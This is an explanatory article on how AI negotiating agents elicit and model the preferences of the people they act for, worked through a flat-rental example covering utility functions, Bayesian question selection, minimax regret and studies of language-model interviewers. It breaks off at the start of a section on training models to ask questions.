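# How AI agents learn what the people they act for want, and what the other side wants

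## What does an agent have to know about the person it acts for?

In automated negotiation, software agents settle the terms of a deal on someone's behalf, such as the price of a car, the renewal of an energy contract or the lease on a flat. Research on it goes back to the early 1980s, but truly autonomous negotiators were still rare outside the laboratory in 2017, when Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues asked what was holding them back in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*. Companies now build such agents on large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) mentions Pine AI, whose agent disputes bills and cancels subscriptions by phone; Google's "Ask for Me", which calls small businesses about prices and availability; and voice agents that book restaurant tables.

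Li, who works at Pine AI, and Shi separate three roles. The principal is the person the agent acts for, who briefs it and receives the result. The agent talks to the counterparty on the principal's behalf. The counterparty is the other side, either a person or that person's own agent, and may want something quite different from what the principal wants. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) uses "principal" not only for consumers but also for firms and platforms that deploy agents.

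Shahidi and colleagues argue that people want an agent that is capable, knows their preferences and acts on them faithfully. They give two reasons why a capable, faithful agent might still not know those preferences. First, people cannot spell out everything they want. Someone who could choose between any two films on Netflix would still find it impractical to rank the whole catalogue. Second, the agent can misread what people do spell out. They expect better models to misread people less, but they expect people to remain unable to say everything they want. This prediction is plausible, but they have not shown it to be true. How much these problems matter depends on the task. Someone selling a house mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so the agent has one trade-off to learn. Someone buying a house may care about the light, the number of bedrooms, the age of the building and the distance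 to a park, often without having said so.

An agent can learn what someone wants by asking them, which is called preference elicitation, or from what they do, which is called preference inference. For example, a house-hunting agent might notice that its principal keeps going back to homes with large windows. Opponent modelling is estimating the counterparty's preferences or strategy during a negotiation, usually from its offers. These methods share much of their mathematics, but principals and counterparties behave differently. A principal has every reason to answer honestly, but may not have the patience to answer. A counterparty often has reasons not to answer honestly. Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues (2015) note in their survey, *Learning about the opponent in automated bilateral negotiation*, that negotiators who reveal what they want risk exploitation, even where sharing would benefit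 both sides.

### The additive utility function

However an agent learns a person's preferences, it needs a way to write them down. The standard way is a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the person prefers. Suppose an agent is negotiating a flat for a tenant. The two sides have three issues to settle: the monthly rent (1,000, 1,100 or 1,200), the length of the lease (6, 12 or 24 months) and the move-in date (the 1st or the 15th). That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible deals, and a patient tenant could put a number on each. With more issues, this soon becomes impractical. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate over only five issues with five options each, which already makes 5⁵ = 3,125 possible deals.

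Most negotiation research therefore scores each issue separately and adds up the results:

U(x) = Σ wᵢ vᵢ(xᵢ), where Σ wᵢ = 1

Here x is a contract and xᵢ is the option it contains for issue i. The value vᵢ(xᵢ) runs from 0 for the worst option on the table to 1 for the best. The weight wᵢ is how much the issue counts in the person's utility function. For the flat, the numbers are these:

| Issue | Tenant's weight | Tenant's option values | Landlord's weight | Landlord's option values |
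|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rent | 0.5 | 1,000: 1; 1,100: 0.5; 1,200: 0 | 0.3 | 1,000: 0; 1,100: 0.5; 1,200: 1 |
| Lease | 0.2 | 6 months: 1; 12: 0.5; 24: 0 | 0.6 | 6 months: 0; 12: 0.5; 24: 1 |
| Move-in date | 0.3 | 1st: 1; 15th: 0 | 0.1 | 1st: 1; 15th: 0 |

The tenant wants a low rent and a short lease, the landlord wants the reverse, and both want the tenancy to start on the 1st. The tenant gives rent a weight of 0.5, lease length 0.2 and start date 0.3, so a contract at 1,000 for 24 months from the 1st scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8 for the tenant.

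This tenant's weight of 0.5 on rent is the value of moving from the highest rent under discussion, 1,200, to the lowest, 1,000, relative to moving from worst to best on the other issues. It does not mean that rent is half of what the tenant cares about in a flat. If the landlord would only discuss rents between 1,000 and 1,020, the same tenant's weight on rent would be much smaller. Weights also determine how much of one issue the tenant would trade for another. Taking 100 off the rent is worth 0.25 to this tenant, and cutting the lease from 12 months to 6 is worth 0.1, so the tenant would pay up to 40 a month more for the shorter lease, if value changes evenly between the listed rents.

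The agent also needs to know the person's reservation value, which is the utility of walking away and depends on their alternatives. The tenant's is 0.55, perhaps because a tolerable flat across town is still available, and the landlord's is 0.35. A deal below the reservation value is worse than no deal, so a rational agent should neither offer nor accept one.

The meaning of these numbers goes back to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. They proved that if a person's choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions, there is a utility function such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. The proof also gives a way to measure utility. We set the worst contract at 0 and the best at 1. For any contract in between, we find the gamble between the best and worst that the person considers exactly as good, and use its probability of winning as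 the utility. A utility of 0.8 means that the tenant would be indifferent between that contract and a gamble with an 80% chance of the ideal one (1,000, 6 months, the 1st) and a 20% chance of the worst (1,200, 24 months, the 15th). Each person's scale has its own two ends, so a tenant's 0.8 and a landlord's 0.8 need not represent equal satisfaction.

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), set out when a person's utility over several issues can be written as a sum. The person must meet a strict condition called additive independence, which means caring only about the chances of each option on each issue, and not about which options arrive together. Suppose one coin toss gives the tenant either a rent of 1,000 for 6 months or 1,200 for 24 months, and another gives either 1,000 for 24 months or 1,200 for 6. Every rent and every lease length has the same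 chance in both tosses, so the additive formula rates them equally (0.65 on average, with a start on the 1st). A real tenant might well object to the first toss because it risks 24 months at the higher rent.

A weaker condition is enough for choices without gambles. Trade-offs among some of the issues must not depend on how the others turn out. *Multiattribute Utility Functions Satisfying Mutual Preferential Independence* (2015) calls this one of the most widely used assumptions in building utility functions. The condition can also fail in ordinary cases. A rent cut of 100 a month saves 600 over a 6-month lease and 2,400 over 24 months. A tenant who thinks in totals might accept the later move-in date in return for the cut on the long lease but refuse the same swap on the short one, a preference that no fixed set of weights can express.

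*Utility Independence and Preferences for Multiattributed Consequences* derives more general utility functions, of which the additive one is a special case, and Baarslag and colleagues describe functions with extra terms for pairs of issues. The agent has to learn more numbers for such functions, often from the same few answers. With some non-linear functions, even computing the utility of a single offer can be intractable. The additive form is probably best seen as an approximation that is practical for an agent to learn and compute.

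No function of a contract's terms can capture everything people care about. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues point out that whether someone accepts a deal also depends on how the parties reached it and how it was described. The same outcome can look better or worse depending on whether the person sees it as a gain or a loss.

### What a wrong weight costs

The landlord now offers the tenant's agent three deals, all starting on the 1st. The last column shows how an agent would score them if it swapped the tenant's weights on rent and lease, using 0.2 for rent and 0.5 for the lease.

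| Deal | Rent | Lease | Tenant's utility | Landlord's utility | Mistaken agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rent | 1,000 | 24 months | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Middle | 1,100 | 12 months | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Short-lease | 1,200 | 6 months | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The low-rent deal is the best of the three for both sides, because each gets what it wants on the issue it cares about more. It is also Pareto-efficient, meaning that none of the 18 contracts would make one side better off without making the other worse off. The middle deal compromises on both rent and lease, which leaves the tenant and the landlord each 0.15 worse off than under the low-rent deal.

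An agent with the right weights takes the low-rent deal, but the mistaken agent takes the short-lease deal. It might make this mistake if the tenant spent most of the briefing complaining about an old lease that was hard to leave. The agent computes 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.8, which is far above the reservation value of 0.55, and accepts. The tenant's actual utility is 0.5, which is 0.3 less than the low-rent deal would have given and 0.05 less than walking away. Picking one of the three offers at random would have yielded 0.65 on average, so here the agent does worse by trusting a wrong model than it would with no model. The landlord also does worse, getting 0.4 instead of 0.7.

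The agent compared the offers and checked the reservation value correctly, but it was in effect choosing for somebody else. Something similar seems to happen with real people. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each had a short chat with an AI agent about their reading, then sent it to trade books with their colleagues' agents. The agents traded well, but the market fell short, mostly because they knew too little about the participants.

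### How to measure the accuracy of a preference model

The simplest measure is the share of all pairs of outcomes that the agent ranks in the same order as the person. Anthropic had each participant rank ten books, which makes 45 pairs. After a five-minute chat, the agent's ranking matched its person's on 61% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The company considers that surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

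Kendall rank correlation puts the same count on a different scale:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of items ranked, C is the number of pairs that the two rankings put in the same order, D is the number they put in opposite orders, and the denominator is the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1, exact reversal gives −1, and unrelated rankings give about 0. If there are no ties, τ is twice the share of correct pairs, minus one, so 61% corresponds to a τ of about 0.22. Li and colleagues used Kendall's τ to measure how well agents model the counterparty. After a negotiation, the agents ranked the issues by their weight to the other side, and the average correlation with the true ranking was 0.491, which corresponds to ordering roughly three pairs in four correctly. This doesn't show that those agents are better judges than the ones trading books, because ordering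 five issues from a negotiation transcript is a different task from ordering ten books after a chat.

Rankings don't show how far apart the ranked items are. To capture that, researchers can measure the distance between the true and estimated weights, or the absolute error for a reservation value. Li and colleagues report an average error of 22.9 points on a 100-point scale for the counterparty's reservation value. In the flat negotiation, an error of that size could lead the tenant's agent to put the landlord's reservation value at 0.58 instead of 0.35. The agent would then dismiss the middle deal, worth 0.55 to the landlord, as one the landlord could never accept.

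What the principal presumably cares about is the utility lost by acting on the model:

loss = U(x*) − U(x̂)

In this formula, U is the person's true utility function, x* is the best available deal according to U, and x̂ is the deal that looks best to the agent. For the agent with the swapped weights, the loss is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. An agent that underestimated the weight on rent as 0.4 and estimated the weight on the lease as 0.3 would still choose the low-rent deal, so its loss would be zero.

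The tenant's loss depends less on how many pairs of contracts the agent misorders than on whether the counterparty happens to offer one of those pairs. The swapped model gets every pair wrong on the landlord's three offers, a τ of −1, yet it orders 123 of the 153 pairs correctly across all 18 possible contracts. That is 80%, with a τ of about 0.62, but many of those pairs are easy, because a cheaper flat on the same lease and date is better under either set of weights. An agent that puts 0.7 on rent, 0.3 on the lease and nothing on the move-in date gets 122 pairs right, one fewer than the swapped model. It causes the tenant no loss, because all three offers start on the 1st and it still picks the low-rent deal.

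That is a reason to care more about utility lost than about rank agreement, but measuring loss has drawbacks too. Loss depends on the offers, so the same model can look much worse in one negotiation than in another. In their survey, Baarslag and colleagues recommend testing a model of the counterparty over a varied set of negotiations, both for accuracy and for the results an agent gets with it. The same advice applies to models of the principal. Calculating loss also requires the true utility function. Li and colleagues knew the true preferences because they assigned them to the negotiating agents. Nobody knows a real tenant's true preferences, so a researcher can only check the agent's model against what the tenant says or chooses.

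## How can a few questions reveal what someone wants?

The tenant's agent cannot look up the tenant's true weights, but it can ask questions that narrow them down enough to choose a deal. All three of the landlord's deals start on the 1st, so the best one is the low-rent deal if the tenant puts more weight on rent than on the lease, and the short-lease deal if the tenant does the opposite. Asking which of the two matters more could therefore be enough. Much of the research on preference elicitation looks for ways to find such questions automatically when there are hundreds of options.

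### What an agent can ask

| Question type | Example for the flat | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | Would you take the low-rent deal for certain, or a 70% chance of your ideal contract and a 30% chance of the worst one? | Whether the low-rent deal's utility is above or below 0.7 |
| Trade-off question | How much more rent would you pay each month to cut the lease from 12 months to 6? | How the weight on the lease compares with the weight on rent |
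| Pairwise comparison | Do you prefer the low-rent deal or the short-lease deal? | Which of the two weights is larger |
| Conjoint analysis | Which of these four contracts would you sign? (repeated with different contracts) | An estimate of all the weights together |

The standard gamble is probably the hardest of these for people to answer. An interviewer traditionally repeats it with different probabilities until the person changes their choice. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) gives a medical example in which patients imagine a pill that cures their condition with some probability and otherwise kills them painlessly. People need training to answer such questions, and many still give inconsistent answers. The result also depends on the order in which the interviewer tries the probabilities. However, the gamble measures utility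 directly.

A trade-off question also yields a number, but the person has to put a price on something they may never have priced. The tenant with a weight of 0.5 on rent should answer that the shorter lease is worth an extra 40 a month. A tenant with the weights on rent and lease swapped would accept the full rise from 1,000 to 1,200, because they would lose 0.2 from the higher rent and gain 0.25 from the shorter lease.

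A pairwise comparison only requires a person to choose between two outcomes. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, note that people are typically better at comparing outcomes than at assessing numbers. But each answer gives only an inequality. If the tenant prefers the low-rent deal to the short-lease deal, the date cancels out and the agent learns that the weight on rent exceeds the weight on the lease, but not by how much.

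In conjoint analysis, a method from market research, people choose repeatedly among complete product descriptions, and the researcher looks for the weights that best explain their choices. A company can pool many customers' answers to design a product, but the tenant's agent needs the weights of one person.

Language models can make any of these questions sound more natural. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes a system in which a statistical procedure picks the comparison and a language model words it.

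### From an answer to a better estimate

In the Bayesian method, the agent starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the utility functions the person might have. Suppose the tenant's agent considers only two possibilities and gives them equal odds. A rent-focused tenant has the weights used so far (0.5 on rent, 0.2 on the lease and 0.3 on the date), and a lease-focused tenant has the first two swapped. The low-rent deal is worth 0.8 to the first tenant and 0.5 to the second, the short-lease deal is worth 0.5 to the first and 0.8 to the second, and the middle deal is worth 0.65 to both. All three deals have an expected utility of 0.65, so the agent has no reason to prefer any of them.

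To learn from an answer, the agent also needs a response model, an assumption about how likely a person with a given utility function is to give each answer. For a choice between x and y, a common assumption is the logistic model:

P(choose x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ(U(x) − U(y))))

The number γ represents how reliably the person chooses. At γ = 0 they choose at random, and as γ grows they almost always pick the option with the higher utility. Suppose γ is 7.3 for the tenant. The low-rent and short-lease deals differ in utility by 0.3 for either kind of tenant, so the tenant picks the better one 90% of the time. The low-rent and middle deals differ by only 0.15, so accuracy falls to 75%. This fits Chajewska and colleagues' remark that people make the most errors when they are close to indifferent.

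The agent then updates its beliefs with Bayes' rule:

P(U | answer) = P(answer | U) × P(U) / P(answer)

Suppose the tenant chooses the low-rent deal over the short-lease deal. The top of the fraction is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 for a rent-focused tenant and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for a lease-focused one. These add up to 0.5, the overall probability of the answer. Dividing each by 0.5 gives a 90% chance that the tenant is rent-focused and a 10% chance that they are lease-focused. The expected utility of the low-rent deal is now 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77, so the agent would choose that deal. If the agent asks another question, it uses the new probabilities as the prior.

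### Choosing the next question

Before asking anything, the agent can calculate how much better it expects to choose once it has heard the answer. This is the question's value of information:

EVOI(q) = Σᵣ P(r) · maxₓ E[U(x) | r] − maxₓ E[U(x)]

To value a question, the agent finds the deal it would choose after each possible answer r and that deal's expected utility. It averages these utilities over the answers and subtracts the expected utility of choosing now, which is 0.65 in the flat example. If the tenant always answered correctly, asking them to choose between the low-rent and short-lease deals would raise expected utility to 0.8, so the question would be worth 0.15. If they answer correctly 90% of the time, expected utility rises to 0.77 and the question is worth 0.12. Asking them to compare the low-rent deal with the middle one is worth only 0.075, because they make more mistakes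 on that comparison. A question about the move-in date is worth nothing, because both kinds of tenant give the date a weight of 0.3 and every available deal starts on the 1st.

Another popular criterion is information gain, the amount by which the agent expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the person, usually measured in bits. The two criteria can favour different questions because some uncertainty doesn't affect which deal is best. Suppose the agent also has no idea whether the tenant would like a parking space, which none of the three deals includes. The tenant can answer that question without error, so it yields one bit, the most that any yes-or-no question can. Asking the tenant to choose between the low-rent and short-lease deals yields only 0.53 bits, because the answer has a 10% chance of being wrong. An agent maximising information gain would therefore ask about parking,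 which wouldn't help it choose a deal.

Information gain makes more sense when the agent doesn't know which choices lie ahead. If the landlord might later offer a parking space, the answer could become useful. Some researchers combine the two aims. *Preference Elicitation For General Random Utility Models* (2013) starts from information gain but adds criteria for predicting what an individual or a group would choose.

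A program built by Chajewska and colleagues computes the best decision given its current beliefs and estimates how much utility the person can expect to lose from that decision. If the loss is below a threshold, the program recommends the decision and stops. Otherwise it asks the standard gamble question with the highest value of information, updates its beliefs and starts again.

They tried this on prenatal testing, where a woman decides which test to have, if any, and whether to end the pregnancy after the result. Doctors had often given every woman over 35 the same advice, although the best choice depends heavily on how each woman feels about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome. The researchers had the utility functions of 51 pregnant women from an earlier study, so they estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women and tested the program on the rest, in a model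 with 108 outcomes.

With a loose threshold, the program asked 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the woman's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. With a stricter threshold, it asked 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the average loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some women needed 16 questions. Some recommendations were much worse than average, with the largest loss reaching 0.28 under the loose threshold and 0.087 under the strict one.

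The program needed so few questions because it asked only those that might change its recommendation, moving from outcome to outcome rather than measuring any one utility precisely. The gambles it offered were also usually far from the point where the woman would be indifferent, which should make the questions easier to answer. However, the test took its answers from utility functions already on file instead of giving the women the new interview, so it could not show whether they would have tired of the questions or contradicted themselves.

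A bored or confused person gives worse answers or stops answering. Chajewska and colleagues suggest subtracting the mental effort of a question from its value, and subtracting less for a second question about the same outcome. If answering each question lowers the tenant's utility by 0.02, the agent should ask them to choose between the low-rent and short-lease deals, because that question is worth 0.12, and skip any question worth less than 0.02. During a negotiation, the agent would also subtract something for the delay.

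### Looking more than one question ahead

The value of information, as defined above, measures the benefit of one question at a time, which can make an agent stop asking too early. Suppose the tenant has chosen the low-rent deal once, so the agent is 90% sure that they are rent-focused. If the agent asks again and the second answer agrees with the first, it keeps the low-rent deal. If the second answer disagrees, the odds return to even, and the low-rent deal is still as good as any other. Neither answer would give the agent a reason to change its choice, so the second question has a value of zero.

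But the agent could ask a third time whenever the first two answers conflict. It would then end up with the right deal 97% of the time instead of 90%, and expected utility would rise from 0.77 to 0.79. The second question is worth something because of what the agent can do afterwards. (This assumes that the tenant's mistakes are independent. A tenant who misunderstood the question the first time would probably misunderstand it again.)

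*A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) treats the whole interview as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which an agent acts over several steps without seeing the true state of the world but gets clues about it from its actions. Here the hidden state is the person's utility function. Each question carries a penalty, and the answer may be wrong. The interview ends when the agent makes a decision. The best plan maximises the expected utility of that decision minus the penalties for the questions asked.

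Boutilier's example has six outcomes arranged in a ring. The person loves two neighbouring outcomes, worth about 0.95 each, and dislikes the other four, worth about 0.05 each, but the agent doesn't know which pair they love. The agent can choose a safe decision worth about 0.75, or a risky decision that is equally likely to lead to either outcome in a neighbouring pair of its choice. If the agent learns that the person loves outcome 1, two pairs are still possible. The best risky decision is then worth 0.95 if the agent guesses the right pair and 0.5 if it doesn't, or 0.725 on average. That is less than 0.75, so the agent would still choose the safe decision.

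No single answer can change the decision, so an agent that looks only one question ahead asks nothing. Boutilier's planner kept asking until the answers identified the pair, which took two questions in one sample interview and three in another. The penalty of 0.02 per question is small compared with the gain from 0.75 to about 0.95. Boutilier reported that the program generally asked few questions, but gave no average.

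Planning like this takes a lot of computation. Even for a problem with four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main computation took about 3.3 hours on a computer of the time. It had to be done only once, and the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. But the program relied on rough approximations, and it sometimes got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions.

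More recent systems search ahead during the conversation instead. *Preference Construction* (2025) combines Bayesian elicitation with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates possible continuations and mostly explores the promising ones. *Model-Free Preference Elicitation* (Martin, Boutilier and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of search without an explicit model of the person's utility function. It trains neural networks on records of earlier conversations to predict, from the questions and answers so far, how the person will answer the next question and how much they will like the final recommendation. Those two predictions are enough to calculate value of information.

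Martin and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users based on two film-rating datasets and one music-review dataset. The system could ask up to ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the user liked science fiction, and the user had a 10% chance of leaving at each step. With the same search method, the learned predictors usually led to better recommendations than Bayesian inference, and in less time. Looking further ahead did not always improve the results. Checking every possible next question led to better recommendations than tree search but took longer, and searching exhaustively more than one step ahead was feasible only on the smallest dataset.

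These results are encouraging for a film service, which has records of many users and some measure of how satisfied they were. They are less informative about a tenant's agent, which may have no comparable conversations to learn from. The researchers also set the limit of ten questions, so the study does not show how many a real person would need.

### Choosing without a prior

A Bayesian agent with a bad prior may never ask the question that would correct it. Suppose the agent hears the tenant complain about an old lease and starts out 95% sure that they are lease-focused, so it plans to take the short-lease deal. If it asked the tenant to compare the low-rent and short-lease deals, an answer in favour of low rent would only raise the probability of a rent-focused tenant from 5% to 32%. The agent would still take the short-lease deal, so it calculates that asking has no value. It expects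 to lose only 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015 by choosing now, but a rent-focused tenant would lose 0.3.

The stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues doesn't protect against this, because the program calculates the expected loss from the same prior. In their experiment, the program usually overestimated the loss, so it tended to ask too many questions rather than too few. But the women in the test came from the same study as the women who supplied the prior. A tenant whose tastes differ from those of earlier tenants could fare much worse.

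Minimax regret needs no prior, only a set of utility functions that the person might have. The regret of a deal under one of these functions is the utility lost by choosing it. Its maximum regret is the worst case over the whole set 𝒰:

MR(x) = max over U in 𝒰 of [maxᵧ U(y) − U(x)]

The agent chooses the deal with the lowest maximum regret.

| Deal | Regret if rent-focused | Regret if lease-focused | Maximum regret |
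|---|---|---|---|
| Low-rent | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Short-lease | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |

The agent picks the middle deal, which leaves the tenant at most 0.15 worse off than the best deal would. It would pick the same deal even if it had good reason to believe the tenant was 90% likely to be rent-focused, because the calculation ignores probabilities. This is why critics often consider minimax regret too cautious. Oddly, under minimax regret, adding an option the agent would not choose can also change its choice among the others.

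Boutilier and colleagues defend the method by pointing out that it is often hard to construct a sensible prior over utility functions, and much easier to put upper and lower bounds on them. They add that a recommendation that is nearly optimal on average can still turn out badly for a particular person, and mention procurement clients who wanted a guarantee that they were not overpaying by much. Excessive caution is also less of a concern if the agent can ask questions, because the answers may quickly reduce the maximum regret.

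It does in the flat example. Suppose the weight on rent could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.5, with the weight on the date fixed at 0.3. The maximum regrets are the same as in the table. If the tenant says they prefer the low-rent deal to the short-lease deal, the weight on rent must be above 0.35. The low-rent deal is best for every weight in that range, so its maximum regret is zero, and the agent can stop asking even though it still doesn't know the exact weight.

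Boutilier and colleagues tested several ways of choosing questions on much larger problems, with 45 simulated users each. They asked each user whether a particular number in the utility function was above or below some value. In a car-rental problem with 150 such numbers, the best strategies cut maximum regret from about 18% of the highest achievable utility to under 2% in 80 questions, and almost to zero in 160. In a house-buying problem, maximum regret fell from 40% to under 5% in about 120 questions. Few tenants would answer that many, although a company making a large purchase might.

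One of the best strategies was to take the current recommendation and the alternative that would make the agent regret it most, then ask about the most uncertain number in either. Always asking about the most uncertain number in the whole utility function worked much worse on the car-rental problem, because it led the agent to ask about cars that did not exist. This strategy has the same weakness as information gain, even though it does not use probabilities.

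The simulated users all answered correctly. A real user's mistake could lead to a bad deal, because the agent treats each answer as certain and discards every utility function that conflicts with it. If the rent-focused tenant chose the short-lease deal by accident, the agent would rule out the true weights and calculate a maximum regret of zero for a deal that gives the tenant 0.3 less utility than the best one. A Bayesian agent with a realistic response model would make the same choice at first, but it would keep some probability on the true weights, and later answers could lead it to a different choice.

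### Recommendations that double as questions

Shopping sites and assistants often show people a shortlist. An agent can use one both to offer something the person will like and to learn about them by asking, "Which of these do you prefer?" In *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) proved that, of all shortlists of a given length, the one that gives the person the highest expected utility from choosing is also the best one to use for that question. This result holds when people choose without error and the agent looks one question ahead.

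To illustrate their argument, suppose the agent asks the tenant to choose between the low-rent and middle deals. If the tenant picks the low-rent deal, they must be rent-focused, so the agent recommends it. If they pick the middle deal, they must be lease-focused, so the agent recommends the short-lease deal, which suits them even better. The agent could instead show the tenant a shortlist of the two deals it might recommend, low-rent and short-lease. A tenant choosing from that list does at least as well as one who answers the question and follows the advice.

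The same step works for any question of this kind, so no question can be worth more than the best shortlist. The best shortlist is also worth at least as much when the agent uses it as a question, because the agent can then recommend whatever the person picks. So the best shortlist is also a best question.

For the flat, the best pair is the low-rent and short-lease deals, which gives an expected utility of 0.8 if the tenant chooses correctly. Pairing either of them with the middle deal gives only 0.725. Listing the deals with the highest individual expected utilities can produce a worse shortlist. If the middle deal were worth 0.7 to both kinds of tenant, it would have the highest expected utility of the three, but pairing it with either of the others would still give only 0.75, because it suits neither kind of tenant especially well.

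*Characterizing EVOI-Sufficient k-Response Query Sets in Decision Problems* (Cohn, Singh and Durfee, 2014) showed that, for an agent looking one question ahead, no question with k possible answers is worth more than asking which of some k decisions is best, so the agent doesn't need to search for more complex questions. When people sometimes answer wrongly, the best shortlist may not be the best question, but Viappiani and Boutilier proved a limit on the difference in value under the logistic response model, and the difference was small in practice.

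The result also saves computing time. *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2011) reports that, for a dataset of 506 options, finding the best question directly took two weeks, while finding the best shortlist took two days. A shortcut repeatedly replaced each option on the list with the one the agent would recommend if the user chose that option. This took 0.05 seconds, though it does not always find the best list. In most of the paper's simulations, the system found the best product after a few questions. For very large catalogues, *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (Vendrov, Lu and colleagues, 2020) rewrites value of information so that standard machine-learning software can optimise it.

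Shortlists also make sense because people get tired of answering questions. If every question is a choice between good options, people can stop whenever they like and take one. The tenant's agent could send the tenant the low-rent and short-lease deals and ask which one to sign.

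## How well do language models question people about their preferences?

A Bayesian interviewer can only ask about issues that are already in its utility function. If nobody thought to include noise, the tenant's agent will never ask about it, and the tenant may end up living above a bar. A language model can ask what the tenant disliked about their last flat and pick up the noise problem from the answer. It also has a prior, because its training text contains a great deal about what people want from a home. But nobody can read that prior off as a set of probabilities, so the agent can't directly calculate a question's value of information. Instead, the prompt usually just tells the model to ask something informative.

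### Interviews by GPT-4

Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) tested whether such interviews work in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, using a method they call GATE. OpenAI's GPT-4 asked people open-ended questions, asked yes-or-no questions, or made up examples for them to judge, such as an imaginary article they might want to read. The interviews covered which online articles people like, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and what a valid email address looks like. After five minutes, each person judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used the transcript to estimate the probability that the person would say yes to each one. The researchers measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to the person's real answers and how quickly that rose during the interview.

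The study had 388 participants, some of whom wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of being interviewed. Interviews predicted people's answers better than asking nothing, although for email addresses only interviews that used made-up examples gave a statistically significant gain. Interviews also predicted answers better than the written paragraphs in most comparisons. Those with yes-or-no questions did better than the paragraphs on all three topics, but the moral test was too small to be sure. Participants found the interviews no more demanding than writing, and often less so.

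The paragraphs seem to have fallen short partly because people didn't notice what they had left out. Participants in the article test rated the coverage of their own paragraphs at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the new cases and 3.9 afterwards. One person wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A tenant writing a brief for an agent could easily leave something out in the same way.

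GATE kept no explicit record of how much each thing mattered to the person. Handa and colleagues added one in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*. Their system, OPEN, first has GPT-4 list ten features of news articles and rank them by likely importance. A Bayesian procedure treats the person's weight on each feature as unknown, with more uncertainty about the features that GPT-4 ranked highly. It then picks the pairwise comparison with the highest expected information gain, and GPT-4 words it as a question illustrated with two invented articles.

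Handa and colleagues swapped parts of the system to test separately how well it asked questions and how well it predicted choices. About 40 people tried each version for five minutes, then chose one article from each of 15 pairs of *New York Times* articles. Given the same questions and answers, the Bayesian procedure predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. It also chose more useful comparisons than GPT-4. But people did much worse when they had to interpret the comparisons without GPT-4's wording, and one reported being "thoroughly confused".

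Open-ended questions worked far better than comparisons when GPT-4 made the predictions, though the full OPEN system did better still. This suggests that much of GPT-4's trouble was in using the answers. One person complained that the open-ended interviewer ignored much of what they typed, "as though it had its own 'agenda'". People's own rankings of the features predicted their choices poorly, so asking for rankings could not replace learning the weights.

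But OPEN is less flexible than a language model alone because it fixes the ten features at the start. It would miss the night worker's need for quiet unless GPT-4 had included noise among them. Both studies also used a model that is now very old, so they can't show how well current models would do.

### Turning a conversation into rules

An agent that works from a transcript has to infer the person's preferences again for every decision. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) introduces CLIPR, which condenses the conversation into a numbered list of rules, such as "Always serve drinks cold". The model starts with about ten example tasks and looks for ways the options differ. It asks about those differences until it judges that it has enough information or reaches a limit, then writes the rules. If its decisions later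 become unusually inaccurate, it can ask another question and revise the rules. It keeps a revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the earlier decisions.

On three benchmarks with simulated users, CLIPR picked the preferred option 83%, 48% and 67% of the time, compared with 64%, 34% and 60% for GATE. Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested both on kitchen decisions, such as which drink to bring, with simulated users and 30 real people. Some situations resembled the examples and others were new.

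| Test | CLIPR | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Similar situations, simulated users | 94.6% | 100% |
| Similar situations, real people | 84.0% | 69.5% |
| New situations, simulated users | 97.6% | 96.3% |
| New situations, real people | 87.3% | 85.3% |

With real people, CLIPR did clearly better than GATE in similar situations, but its small lead in new ones was not statistically significant. Both methods did worse with real people than with simulated users, and with simulated users GATE had done better in similar situations. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GATE could ask simulated users up to 15 questions and real people only five. But someone who tested only on simulated users would still have chosen the wrong method for similar situations.

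Of the 30 participants, 29 agreed that CLIPR's rules represented their preferences accurately, even though the rules led to the wrong choice about one time in seven. A tenant's approval of an agent's summary is therefore weak evidence that the agent will choose well.

CLIPR's safeguard also depends on the person accepting or correcting every decision. That is realistic for a kitchen robot that brings drinks every day, but the tenant signs one lease, so the agent would have few earlier decisions to check its rules against.

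### Training models to ask better questions

Researchers have also begun to train models to ask questions, instead of just prompting them to. A common approach is to start with a complete description of what someone wants, hide part of it, and train the model to recover that part by asking.

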